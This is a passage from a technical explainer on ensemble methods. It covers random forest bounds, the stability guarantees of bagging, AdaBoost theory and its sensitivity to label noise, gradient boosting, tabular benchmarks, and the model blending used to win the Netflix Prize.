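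Breiman explained the results with a bound that has two ingredients. On one input, the forest's margin is the share of trees that vote for the correct label minus the largest share that vote for any wrong one. The strength s is the average margin over all inputs. With two labels and trees that are right 70% of the time, s is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The forest is wrong when its margin is below zero, which means at least s below the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of that is at most the variance of the margin divided by s². In a large forest, the only variance left is the part that the trees share, which is at most ρ̄(1 − s²), where ρ̄ is the average correlation between two trees' margins. Therefore:

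error ≤ ρ̄(1 − s²) / s²

One of Breiman's simulations shows that the bound is loose. He generated data with ten labels and 1,000 yes-or-no variables, each nearly useless by itself. Random guessing gives an error of 90%, and the best possible classifier gives 1.0%.

| Variables tried at each split | Average error of one tree | Strength | Correlation | Bound on the error | Forest's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
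| 1 | 80% | 0.069 | 0.012 | 249% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.045 | 87% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.065 | 77% | 2.8% |

The bound ranks the three forests correctly, but a value of 249% is useless as a prediction. One forest was wrong 2.8% of the time even though its trees were wrong 60% of the time, an extreme example of how weak trees can form an accurate forest when their wrong votes are scattered.

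The best value of F depends on the data. Breiman trained 400,000 trees on sonar recordings with 60 variables, varying F from 1 to 50. Strength stopped rising at about F = 4, but the correlation kept rising, so the error was lowest when F was between 4 and 8 and then rose slowly. On the larger satellite data set, strength and correlation both rose slowly as F increased, and the error fell slightly. He conjectured that on larger and more complex data sets, strength keeps rising up to higher values of F.

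Adding trees doesn't cause overfitting. The trees are independent draws from one random procedure, so by the law of large numbers the share of votes for each label converges to a fixed value on every input, and the forest's error converges to a limit. This argument doesn't guarantee a low limit, and as with any majority vote, the error may not fall steadily as it approaches the limit.

Out-of-bag examples can also show which variables matter. Breiman shuffled the values of one variable among the out-of-bag examples and recorded how much the error rose. In a data set of 16 votes by 435 members of the US Congress, shuffling one vote tripled the error in predicting each member's party, and a forest trained on that vote alone was about as accurate as one trained on all 16. The measure can mislead when variables carry overlapping information. In the diabetes data, the variable that ranked second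 in importance added almost no accuracy once the first was in the model.

### Stability as a guarantee

If a hospital deletes one patient's record and retrains its model, the predictions for other patients should barely change. Soloff and colleagues call a learner (ε, δ)-stable if, for every training set of n examples and every input, deleting a single example moves the prediction by more than ε for at most a fraction δ of the examples. They cite Kim and Barber (2023), who showed that no test that treats the learner as a black box can reliably confirm stability without far more data than the learner trains on. A method that makes any learner stable is therefore useful.

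Their theorem applies to any learner whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that a given example is in a given sample. Then bagging with an unlimited number of samples is (ε, δ)-stable whenever

δε² ≥ (1 / (4(n − 1))) · p / (1 − p)

The idea of the proof is short. Deleting example i has the same effect as discarding every model whose sample contained it. The change in the averaged prediction is therefore

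Δᵢ = Cov(f, Iᵢ) / (1 − p)

where f is the prediction from a random sample and Iᵢ is 1 if that sample contains example i and 0 if it doesn't. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼, and it can't correlate strongly with n independent events at once. If samples include each example independently, this gives

Σᵢ Δᵢ² ≤ p / (4(1 − p))

In an ordinary bootstrap sample the events are slightly dependent, which slightly weakens the bound. With p = 0.632, the right-hand side is about 0.43 however many examples there are, so the limit on their combined influence doesn't grow with their number. With 1,000 examples, at most 50 can each move a prediction by more than about 0.093.

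The guarantee covers any data, including inputs unlike the training data, and Soloff and colleagues prove that, for samples drawn without replacement, nobody can improve it by more than a constant factor without assuming something about the learner. It still leaves out a good deal:

- It does not make predictions accurate.
- It does not protect against the single most influential example. A learner that outputs 1 for inputs it saw in training and 0 for all others has a bagged output of 0.632 on a training input, and deleting that one example sends it to 0. This uses up nearly the whole budget, since 0.632² ≈ 0.40.
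- It covers the averaged number, and a change from 0.501 to 0.499 is enough to flip a label.
- It assumes an unlimited number of samples. For the 1,000-example case, the version for finite ensembles requires about 1,000 models, and then guarantees only twice both values (0.19 for 100 examples). Soloff and colleagues concede that needing about as many models as examples is usually unrealistic.

They tested the theorem on subbagging, a variant of bagging that samples the data without repeats, using 10,000 models each trained on half the data. Subbagging stabilised very deep regression trees and a logistic regression with 200 variables and 500 examples. With 1,000 examples, the logistic regression was already stable, and subbagging left it about as stable.

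Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, prove a similar result for deleting an input variable instead of an example. If each learner gets a random share q of the d variables and its outputs lie between −M and M, the average squared change from deleting one variable is at most

(M² / (d − 1)) · q / (1 − q)

Giving each learner a smaller share of the variables makes the ensemble more stable. For outputs between 0 and 1, M is effectively ½. With 60 variables, the typical (root-mean-square) change is then at most about 0.065 if each learner gets 30 of them, and about 0.022 if each gets 6. The bound limits only the average over variables, so a single variable, like the decisive vote in the Congress data, can still matter a great deal.

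Random forests are harder to analyse because they draw new variables at every split, and changing the first split changes all the later ones. Ma and Sun extend the bound to such step-by-step learners, assuming that no step amplifies a difference by more than a fixed factor. The bound grows with the square of the number of steps in the simplest case and exponentially if each step amplifies differences, so it could be very weak for deep trees. In their experiments with random forests, sensitivity to a missing variable helped predict the gap between training and test error, even after they accounted for sensitivity to a missing example.

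### Stability as measured

Edelhertz and colleagues tested whether subbagging makes labels more stable in practice. They used verbal autopsies, interviews with relatives of the deceased used to assign a cause of death where full autopsies are rare. They trained the models on 6,115 records and predicted which of five causes applied to each of 1,726 deaths in Dar es Salaam. They retrained each model 500 times, leaving out one training record each time, and measured how often a death's predicted cause changed. Each subbagged ensemble had 500 models trained on half the data.

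| Classifier | Accuracy, single → subbagged | Labels changed, average death | Labels changed, worst death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 58.1% → 59.0% | 15.5% → 1.1% | 98.6% → 90.8% |
| Gradient boosting | 54.2% → 56.8% | 15.9% → 0.3% | 100% → 82.6% |
| Decision tree | 56.8% → 54.7% | 0.2% → 1.3% | 15.8% → 91.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 51.7% → 51.6% | 0.0% → 1.2% | 8.2% → 98.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 38.5% → 39.5% | 0.0% → 1.9% | 28.4% → 97.6% |

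Subbagging made the two unstable classifiers much more stable and the three stable ones less stable. The random choice of samples caused the loss of stability. For naive Bayes, a simple probability model, the labels changed about as often when the researchers deleted nothing and only drew new samples. A model trained on half the data can differ a lot from one trained on all of it, and averaging 500 such models doesn't completely remove the differences. Increasing the number to 2,500 did not improve the result for the worst death (98.5%). These findings also complicate the influence explanation, because subbagging evened out the influence of the training records for the stable classifiers too, but increased their total influence.

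Whether a learner counts as stable depends on how much the data change. The decision tree in the table looks stable when one record is removed. When Edelhertz and colleagues retrained it on bootstrap samples, its labels changed 31.7% of the time, and subbagging cut this to 12.5%. For linear discriminant analysis, another stable classifier, the single model lost its advantage under larger changes to the data, but subbagging never became clearly better.

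Most of the remaining changes affect deaths where two causes are almost tied. Soloff and colleagues had separately proposed a rule for such cases, the inflated argmax, which returns more than one label when the top probabilities are close. Edelhertz and colleagues counted a prediction as fully stable if the smaller set of labels was contained in the larger one. By that measure, combining the rule with subbagging cut the neural network's changes to 0.0% for the average death and 2.2% for the worst, with an average of 1.06 labels per death. The share of deaths given only the correct cause fell from 59.0% to 57.0%.

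## How does boosting turn weak predictors into a strong one, and why do wrong labels hurt it?

Bagging and random forests combine trees that are trained independently. Boosting trains its members in sequence, and each new one concentrates on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. The members can be very poor classifiers, because boosting began as an answer to the question of whether such classifiers could be combined into a strong one.

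In the late 1980s, Kearns and Valiant asked whether a weak learner is enough to build a strong one. A weak learner is an algorithm that does slightly better than guessing on yes-or-no problems. However one weights the training examples, it returns a classifier whose weighted error is at most ½ − γ, for some fixed γ above zero, so an error that never exceeds 45% is low enough. A strong learner can bring the error as close to zero as one likes, given enough data. In *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1999) compare the weak learner to an expert on horse racing who can't explain a whole betting strategy but can always offer a rule of thumb for a given set of races, such as backing the horse with the most recent wins.

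Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that a weak learner, one only slightly better than chance, can be turned into a strong one. His construction trains three classifiers with the weak learner: one on the original examples, one on a reweighted mixture where the first classifier is right exactly half the time, and one on examples where the first two disagree. The three then vote. If each has an error of at most ε on its own examples, the vote's error is at most 3ε² − 2ε³, so a bound of 0.40 falls to 0.352. Repeating the construction with each trio as the new weak learner lowers the bound to 0.284, 0.197, 0.101 and 0.028. The same formula gives the error of a vote among three classifiers whose mistakes are independent, so Schapire's choice of examples gives the benefit of independence without assuming it.

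### AdaBoost, round by round

Freund and Schapire introduced AdaBoost in 1995. Earlier boosting algorithms needed to know γ in advance, while AdaBoost adapts to whatever error each classifier turns out to have. With labels written as +1 and −1, it works as follows:

1. Give each of the n training examples a weight of 1/n.
2. Train a weak classifier h on the weighted examples. Its error ε is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
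3. Give the classifier a vote weight of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is larger for smaller errors.
4. Multiply the weight of every misclassified example by e^α and of every other example by e^(−α), then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds. For a new input, add up α·h(x) over all the classifiers and predict the sign of the total, F(x).

If ten points each have a weight of 0.1 and the first classifier misses three of them, its error is 0.3 and its vote weight is ½ ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.424. The weight of each missed point rises from 0.1 to 0.153, and the weight of each of the others falls to 0.065. After rescaling, the missed points weigh 0.167 each and the others 0.071 each, so the three missed points have half the total weight.

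Step 4 always leaves the missed examples with exactly half the total weight. The classifier just trained therefore has an error of 50% on the new weights, and the weak learner has to return a different one. Bagging gets different members only if the learner is unstable, but AdaBoost can force them to differ because it can change the training data much more drastically.

Suppose that the second classifier misses three points that the first got right, and the third misses the remaining four. Call the groups A, B and C:

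| Round | Points missed | Error | Vote weight | Weight of each A point afterwards | Each B point | Each C point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (three points) | 0.300 | 0.424 | 0.167 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 2 | B (three points) | 0.214 | 0.650 | 0.106 | 0.167 | 0.045 |
| 3 | C (four points) | 0.182 | 0.752 | 0.065 | 0.102 | 0.125 |

The classifiers are wrong on three, three and four of the ten points, but their weighted vote is right on all ten because only one classifier is wrong on each point and the other two outweigh it.

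Freund and Schapire also proved a bound on the training error. Write Z for the total weight in a round just before rescaling. Following the updates through T rounds shows that example i ends up with weight exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) / (n·Z₁Z₂…Z_T), where yᵢ is its label. The weights sum to 1, so

(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) = Z₁Z₂…Z_T

Each misclassified example adds at least 1 to the sum on the left, because yᵢF(xᵢ) is zero or negative there. The training error is therefore at most the product on the right, and with AdaBoost's choice of α each factor is

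Z = 2√(ε(1 − ε)) = √(1 − 4γ²), where γ = ½ − ε

For the first round above, the factor is 2√0.21 = 0.917. The three rounds give a bound of 0.58, which is loose, since the vote makes no mistakes. But the bound shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With 1,000 examples and an error of 0.3 in every round, it drops below 1/1,000 after 80 rounds, so the training error must then be zero. With an error of 0.45, this takes 1,375 rounds.

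Boosting depends on the weak learner continuing to beat chance as the weighted examples get harder each round. With many labels, the basic algorithm also needs each classifier to be right at least half the time, which is well above chance. Freund and Schapire describe variants that relax this requirement.

### Why does the test error keep falling?

Freund and Schapire's first bound on the test error grew with the number of rounds, so it predicted that long runs would overfit. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) reports the opposite result in an experiment on images of letters. One decision tree had a test error of 13.8%, and bagging 1,000 trees reduced it to 6.6%. AdaBoost's training error reached zero after five trees, when its test error was 8.4%. Its test error then fell to 3.1% after 1,000 trees, by which time the ensemble contained more than two million tree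 nodes.

Lower variance can't be the whole explanation, because Schapire and colleagues found cases where boosting increased the variance and still reduced the error. They proposed looking instead at how decisively the ensemble classifies each training example. An example's margin is the correct label's lead in the vote, as in a random forest, but counted in vote weight instead of trees. In the ten-point example, all ten points are classified correctly after three rounds, but the margins are 0.54 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.18 for C. The C points have the narrowest margin and therefore the largest weight in round four, so AdaBoost keeps focusing on points with narrow margins even after it classifies every training point correctly.

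On the letter data, for example, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5 after five rounds of boosting, and none did after 100 rounds.

To connect margins with test error, Schapire and colleagues used a sampling argument. Draw 50 classifiers at random from the ensemble, in proportion to their vote weights, and let them vote equally. If an example has a margin of 0.5, this small committee gives the same label as the full ensemble with a probability of at least 99.8%, whether the ensemble has 100 members or 100,000. An ensemble with large margins is therefore close to a simple one, and simple classifiers generalise. The resulting bound holds with high probability for every threshold θ above zero:

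test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin ≤ θ) + O(√(d / (nθ²))), ignoring logarithms

Here d is the VC dimension of the weak classifiers, which measures their complexity as the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. The number of rounds does not appear in the bound. Schapire and colleagues concede that the bound is too loose to predict actual error rates, but offer it as an explanation for the shape of the curves.

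### Breiman's counterexample

If margins explain AdaBoost's success, an algorithm that produces larger margins should do better. Breiman built one in 1999 and called it arc-gv. It differs from AdaBoost only in the vote weight, which becomes

α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε) − ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the smallest margin of any training example so far. If ρ is 0.18, a classifier with an error of 0.3 gets a vote weight of about 0.24 instead of 0.42. Arc-gv provably pushes the smallest margin towards its largest possible value, provided that the weak learner finds good enough classifiers. Breiman ran it on trees with a fixed number of leaves. It had larger margins than AdaBoost and a worse test error on almost every data set. He also had a bound based on the smallest margin alone, which, according to *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010), shrinks like (ln n)/n, much faster than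 the √((ln n)/n) in Schapire and colleagues' bound. The sharper bound therefore favored the algorithm that performed worse.

Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 500 rounds and 16-leaf trees, and confirmed the finding. They then measured the depth of the trees:

| AdaBoost / arc-gv | Test error (%) | Smallest margin | Tree depth |
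|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits, 1 or 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits, 4 or 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Arc-gv's trees were deeper, and individually they had a larger gap between training and test error. The margin bound includes a complexity term, so Reyzin and Schapire argue that arc-gv got its larger margins by using more complex trees, and that its results don't contradict the theory. This explanation fits four of the rows, but it hardly fits the digits 1 and 7, where the trees are almost equally deep and arc-gv's error is nearly twice as high.

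Their second experiment held complexity fixed by using decision stumps, which are trees with a single question. After 100 rounds, arc-gv's smallest margin was usually larger than AdaBoost's, but its average margin was much smaller (0.07 against 0.27 on the breast cancer data). AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five data sets, though mostly by less than half a percentage point. The bound of Schapire and colleagues depends on the whole distribution of margins, so this result doesn't contradict it either.

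Theorists have since improved the bounds. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues derived one that is sharper than Breiman's and does not rest on the smallest margin, and Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, reports a proof that pins down AdaBoost's worst-case error up to a constant factor:

test error ≈ d·ln(nγ²/d) / (nγ²) + ln(1/δ)/n

The formula's guarantee can fail with probability up to δ, and it requires at least (ln n)/γ² rounds. With 1,000 examples and errors of at most 0.3, that is 173 rounds, enough to give every training example a margin above 0.1. The proof relies on this margin. The preprint credits conversations with ChatGPT 5.5 for the idea behind its main theorem. The bound for the best possible boosting algorithm has no logarithm in its first term. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) shows that a majority vote of three large-margin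 classifiers matches that optimum in expected error.

So large margins guarantee a low test error when there is enough data. But a worst-case rate with an unknown constant doesn't explain why AdaBoost beat arc-gv on a few thousand images of digits. As far as I can judge from these results, that part of Breiman's objection still stands.

### How wrong labels take over the weights

AdaBoost puts more weight on training examples whose labels it fails to predict. A good classifier should fail to predict wrong labels, so mislabeled examples, known as label noise, gain weight.

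If one of the three points that the first classifier missed in the ten-point example is mislabelled, its weight rises from 0.10 to 0.17. The second classifier has learned the real pattern, so it misses the same point, along with two of the seven lighter ones, and the mislabelled point's weight rises to 0.27. The third classifier also misses it, with one other light point, and its weight reaches 0.42. Any fourth classifier with an error below 0.42 must reproduce the wrong label, even if that means getting several correctly labelled points wrong.

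Dietterich (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, found that bagging copes much better than boosting with substantial label noise. On 33 data sets without added noise, AdaBoost was significantly better than bagging on eight and worse on one. Dietterich then took nine data sets, switched a random share of the labels to wrong ones, and counted the significant differences (wins–losses–ties):

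| Labels switched | AdaBoost against one tree | Bagging against one tree | AdaBoost against bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 4–0–5 | 5–0–4 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 6–0–3 | 1–5–3 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 5–0–4 | 1–6–2 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 7–0–2 | 0–6–3 |

Wrong labels in one example out of twenty were enough to reverse the ranking. The exact counts deserve some caution. Dietterich notes that his significance test finds differences too readily, and he chose data sets on which the methods had already differed. He also switched labels before splitting off the test data, so the test labels were noisy too. These problems are unlikely to explain a change from 5–0 to 0–6.

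Dietterich examined why wrong labels hurt AdaBoost on a set of 2,800 medical records, 560 of them mislabelled. The mislabelled records soon carried half of AdaBoost's total weight, so on average each weighed four times as much as a correctly labelled one. Many of the trees trained on those weights were wrong about 45% of the time, close to guessing. With bagging, the wrong labels made the trees more diverse. Dietterich's explanation, which he did not test, is that each bootstrap sample leaves out some of the mislabelled records, so each tree copies a different set of mistakes and the vote cancels many of them.

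### Is the loss function to blame?

AdaBoost's weights grow exponentially, so a gentler formula might reduce the harm from wrong labels. AdaBoost lowers the average of exp(−yF(x)) step by step, and other boosting algorithms do the same with a different function of yF(x). LogitBoost, for example, uses the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−yF(x))), which grows only roughly in proportion to the size of F(x) when a prediction is confidently wrong.

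Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that changing the convex loss does not, in general, protect boosting from wrong labels. For any convex, decreasing loss that meets mild conditions, and any noise rate between 0 and ½, there is a data set that the booster learns perfectly from clean labels but gets right only half the time when each label is flipped at random with that probability. Stopping early or putting a fixed cap on the total vote weight doesn't help.

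The data set has only four examples, each a pair of numbers, and all four have the label +1. There are two weak classifiers, which output the first and the second number. For a small γ the examples are:

- (1, 0), an easy example
- (γ, −γ), twice
- (γ, 5γ)

Voting with the first number alone classifies all four examples correctly. But if 10% of the labels flip and γ = 0.01, AdaBoost's exponential loss is lowest with a vote weight of about 1.13 on the first number and 10.4 on the second. The two copies of (0.01, −0.01) then get a score of 0.0113 − 0.104, which is negative, so the booster misclassifies half of the data.

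The easy example causes the trouble because a convex loss penalizes a few very confident mistakes more than several small ones. A large weight on the first number would make the vote confidently wrong on the easy example's flipped copies, which would raise the loss sharply. With that weight held down, the first number is too small to matter on the other three examples, so the booster can lower its loss there only by using the second number. The example (γ, 5γ) pushes the second number's weight up more strongly than the two copies of (γ, −γ) push it down.

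### Remedies

One remedy is a non-convex loss whose penalty levels off, so the algorithm can stop trying to fit an example it keeps getting wrong. Freund's BrownBoost does this, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) presents experiments that support his claim that it tolerates label noise. The drawback is extra parameters, and the paper offers only a rule of thumb for setting them. The paper also reports that LogitBoost, which many people consider less sensitive to noise than AdaBoost, still fails when the noise is high.

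Another remedy is to replace the weighted vote with a branching program, which uses the weak classifiers to sort examples into bins step by step. Long and Servedio point out that boosters of this kind provably tolerate random noise at any rate below ½, but probably need a lot of data because they divide it among the bins.

In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) conclude that the failure in Long and Servedio's theorem came from the restricted class of models. They dispute the usual reading, that noise defeats every booster with a convex loss. They kept the convex loss and the general boosting recipe, but replaced the weighted vote over two numbers with richer models such as decision trees. On Long and Servedio's data, their algorithm learns the best possible predictor at any noise level.

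This is consistent with Dietterich's finding that boosting full decision trees failed. In Long and Servedio's data, each example appears many times, mostly with the correct label, so a tree that isolates an example can predict the majority label. In ordinary data, an example usually appears once, so a tree that isolates it can only copy its label, even when that label is wrong. Mansour and colleagues assume access to the whole domain and make no claim about new data.

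The simplest remedies are to clean the labels or to use bagging instead of boosting. AdaBoost can help with the cleaning, since the examples it weights most heavily are a good place to look for mistakes.

### Gradient boosting

Most boosting today is gradient boosting, which Friedman described in 2001 in *Greedy Function Approximation*. It applies the idea of correcting earlier mistakes to any differentiable loss, including losses for predicting numbers. For squared error it works as follows:

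1. Predict the average of the training targets for every example.
2. Compute each example's residual, which is the true value minus the current prediction.
3. Fit a small tree to the residuals.
4. Add the tree's output, multiplied by a learning rate such as 0.1, to the current prediction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and use held-out data to decide when to stop.

Suppose four houses, from smallest to largest, sold for 200, 220, 300 and 400 thousand dollars. The first prediction for every house is the average, 280, so the residuals are −80, −60, 20 and 120. The best tree with a single split separates the two smaller houses from the two larger ones, and outputs −70 and +70. With a learning rate of 0.5, the predictions become 245 for the smaller pair and 315 for the larger, and the mean squared error drops from 6,200 to 2,525. The new residuals are −45, −25, −15 and 85. The next tree isolates the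 largest house, and the error drops to about 719.

The word "gradient" refers to step 2. The residual is the direction in which a small change in the prediction reduces half the squared error fastest. For other losses, the tree fits the corresponding slope. With the logistic loss and labels of 0 and 1, this is the label minus the predicted probability, which always lies between -1 and 1, so a mislabelled example has limited influence. If the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1%, the example has about twice the influence of a borderline one. Under AdaBoost's exponential loss, it would have about ten times the influence. The logistic loss therefore reduces the problem that Dietterich measured, but Long and Servedio's theorem covers it too.

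In a gradient-boosted ensemble, each tree after the first predicts the residuals, the errors left by the trees before it, so its output makes no sense by itself. Adding the trees together reduces bias, which bagging does not do, because a sum of small trees can represent patterns that no single small tree can. But extra trees can make predictions worse, because after enough rounds the residuals are mostly noise.

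### Where boosted trees stand on tabular data

Gradient-boosted trees became a standard choice for tabular data (rows and columns), such as patient records or loan applications. The best-known implementations are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Høgsgaard notes that they are still used, for instance, when a single prediction has to be fast.

Their main rivals are neural networks and tabular foundation models. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without further training.

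*TabArena* (2025) compares the three groups on a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating. At its launch in June 2025, boosted trees were still among the best models. Neural networks had caught up with them when given more time and when several versions of the same network with different settings were combined. Foundation models did best on the smaller data sets. Combining models of different kinds gave better results than any kind alone, as one would expect if their mistakes differ.

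The foundation models are changing fastest, so the 2025 ranking may not hold for long. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) uses 51 TabArena data sets and lists seven foundation models among its methods, two of them in versions published in 2026. The same three libraries, which date from 2016 to 2018, lead the boosted-tree entries.

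## How did ensembles win prediction contests, and why did Netflix not deploy the Prize winner?

Mixing models of different kinds gave the best results on TabArena, but a mixed ensemble needs a rule for how much each member counts. A plain average treats a strong model and a weak one alike. Contest entrants usually learn the weights from data instead, a technique called stacking or blending. Sill, Takacs and colleagues (2009), in *Feature-Weighted Linear Stacking*, use the two words interchangeably. In its simplest form, the combined prediction for an input x is

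b(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ(x)

where gᵢ(x) is the prediction of member i and wᵢ is its weight. A linear regression finds the weights with the lowest squared error. A second model, such as a small neural network, can replace the regression and take the members' predictions as its inputs.

The weights have to come from examples that the members did not train on. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, makes no errors on its own training data, because the most similar example is the input itself. The regression would give it all the weight, although on new data it may be the worst member. The usual procedure in the contest described below was:

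1. Set aside some labelled examples and train every member on the rest.
2. Let the members predict the examples that were set aside.
3. Fit the weights, or the second model, to these predictions and the true answers.
4. Retrain every member on all the data, and combine the new predictions with the weights from step 3.

Sill and colleagues concede that this is hard to justify rigorously, but it worked well in practice. The standard alternative is to split the data into K parts and train K versions of each member, leaving out a different part each time, so that every example gets a prediction from a version that was not trained on it.

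### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It released 100,480,507 ratings, from one to five stars, by 480,189 customers on 17,770 films. Almost 99% of the possible pairs of customer and film had no rating (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012, *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*). Netflix scored entries by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual stars. Cinematch's error was 0.9525, so the target was 0.8572.

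Netflix held back another 2.8 million ratings for scoring. Half of them, the quiz set, determined a team's place on the public leaderboard. The other half, the test set, decided the prize, and contestants didn't know which ratings were in which half. Quiz scores were slightly lower than test scores. Cinematch scored 0.9514 on the quiz set, and the target was 0.8563. The figures below are quiz scores unless marked as test scores.

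The most successful models used matrix factorisation, which starts from a baseline. In an example from *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009), the average rating is 3.7, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more and Joe tends to give 0.3 less, so the baseline for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9. Matrix factorisation then learns a short list of numbers for every customer and every film. If Joe's numbers are (0.8, −0.5) and the film's are (1.0, 0.2), the match between them adds 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7 to the baseline, and the prediction is 4.6. Other entries averaged Joe's ratings of similar films, or used restricted Boltzmann machines, which are neural networks whose hidden units summarise the pattern of a customer's ratings.

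After a year, the team KorBell won a $50,000 Progress Prize for improving on Cinematch by 8.43%, to an error of about 0.871. Amatriain, a Netflix employee, reported in *Big & Personal* (2013) that the team's blend combined 107 algorithms and had taken more than 2,000 hours of work. Matrix factorisation alone had an error of 0.8914, a Boltzmann machine alone had 0.8990, and a linear blend of the two had about 0.88. Matrix factorisation therefore delivered about three-quarters of the improvement by itself, the pair delivered roughly nine-tenths, and the other 105 algorithms added the last tenth.

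The scores also suggest how similar the two models' mistakes were. If the blend weighted them about equally, its squared error was

0.88² ≈ (0.8914² + 0.8990² + 2ρ × 0.8914 × 0.8990) / 4

which gives an error correlation ρ of roughly 0.93. Some of this overlap is noise that no model can predict, because people don't rate films consistently. Amatriain notes that the noise limit was fairly close to the Prize's target, which may be why the last fractions took so much effort.

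### Choosing members to suit the blend

Koren set most of his models' constants by hand, one at a time, and knew that the result wasn't optimal. In his experience, over-tuning a single predictor didn't really improve the blend. He used an automatic search for only one model, and it lowered that model's error by 0.0016.

Two Austrian researchers who were later among the winners took this further. *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) describes how, in the autumn of 2008, they stopped training each model for its own accuracy and began training the models one after another. After each pass through the data, they refitted the blend of the new model with all the earlier ones, and they stopped when the blend's error was lowest. In a large ensemble, this meant training models well past the point where their own error was lowest, because the blend kept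 improving. Koren also found overtraining useful. The error of one of his Boltzmann machines rose from 0.8928 after 90 passes to 0.8949 after 140, and he put both versions in the blend.

Even with members chosen this way, the gains shrank quickly. Töscher and colleagues ranked 391 predictors by starting with the best and repeatedly adding the one that helped the blend most. They then trained neural networks to blend the predictors at the top of the ranking:

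| Predictors in the blend | RMSE |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8645 |
| 5 | 0.8637 |
| 10 | 0.8623 |
| 20 | 0.8609 |
| 50 | 0.8598 |
| 100 | 0.8592 |
| 120 | 0.8590 |

Going from three predictors to 20 lowered the error by 0.0036, and adding the next hundred lowered it by another 0.0019. A blend of the 40 lowest-ranked predictors scored 0.8624, about the same as the top ten, even though those 40 were mostly redundant given the others.

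### Blending the blends

None of the blends in the table reached the target, so the leading teams looked for better ways to combine what they had. Fixed weights ignore the fact that a model can be good for some customers and poor for others. Sill and colleagues let each weight depend on facts about the case, which they call meta-features, such as how many films the customer has rated:

wᵢ(x) = Σⱼ vᵢⱼ fⱼ(x)

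Here fⱼ(x) is a meta-feature and vᵢⱼ is a learned number. For example, if a model's weight is 0.2 + 0.1 × ln(number of ratings), the weight is 0.43 for a customer who has rated 10 films and 0.73 for one who has rated 200. Ordinary linear regression can still fit the vᵢⱼ, because its inputs are the products of meta-features and predictions. With 119 models, fixed weights gave a test error of 0.8634, and 24 meta-features lowered it to 0.8614.

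The winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, was a merger of three teams. It built many second-level blends with neural networks and boosted trees, often on different subsets of the predictors so that the blends would differ too. A final regression then combined about 820 sets of predictions from both single models and blends.

The team fitted this last regression to the quiz set, although Netflix had never released the quiz ratings. A regression doesn't need the individual ratings. It needs the sums of products between the predictors, which the team could compute, and one sum for each predictor x with the true ratings y:

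Σ xy = ½ [Σ y² + Σ x² − Σ (y − x)²]

The team knew the variance of the quiz ratings, which gives the first term once the ratings are centred on their mean. It could compute the second term from its own predictions. The third term is the number of ratings times the square of the predictor's leaderboard score. The team could therefore use each leaderboard submission to work out how closely that predictor followed the hidden ratings.

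Fitting hundreds of weights to the quiz set could produce a good quiz score but a disappointing test score. Bell estimated that using 800 predictors would make the quiz error look about 0.0007 too low. To reduce this effect, the team used ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero. The winning entry's error was 0.8554 on the quiz set and 0.8567 on the test set. Cinematch's error was also higher on the test set, by 0.0011, so the test ratings were probably just a little harder to predict.

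The number of models the winners needed depends on what counts as a model. Töscher and colleagues show that 18 predictors were enough to pass the 10% mark on the quiz set, but 11 of the 18 were blends. The strongest combined 1,149 small neural networks, each blending three randomly chosen predictors.

When the team first passed the 10% mark, the rules gave everyone else 30 days to beat it. Koren responded by working on blending with gradient-boosted trees, because he thought that even a novel and accurate predictor was unlikely to make a difference. His trees scored 0.8603 with 454 predictors and 0.8606 with 75. Most of the other strong teams joined forces as The Ensemble.

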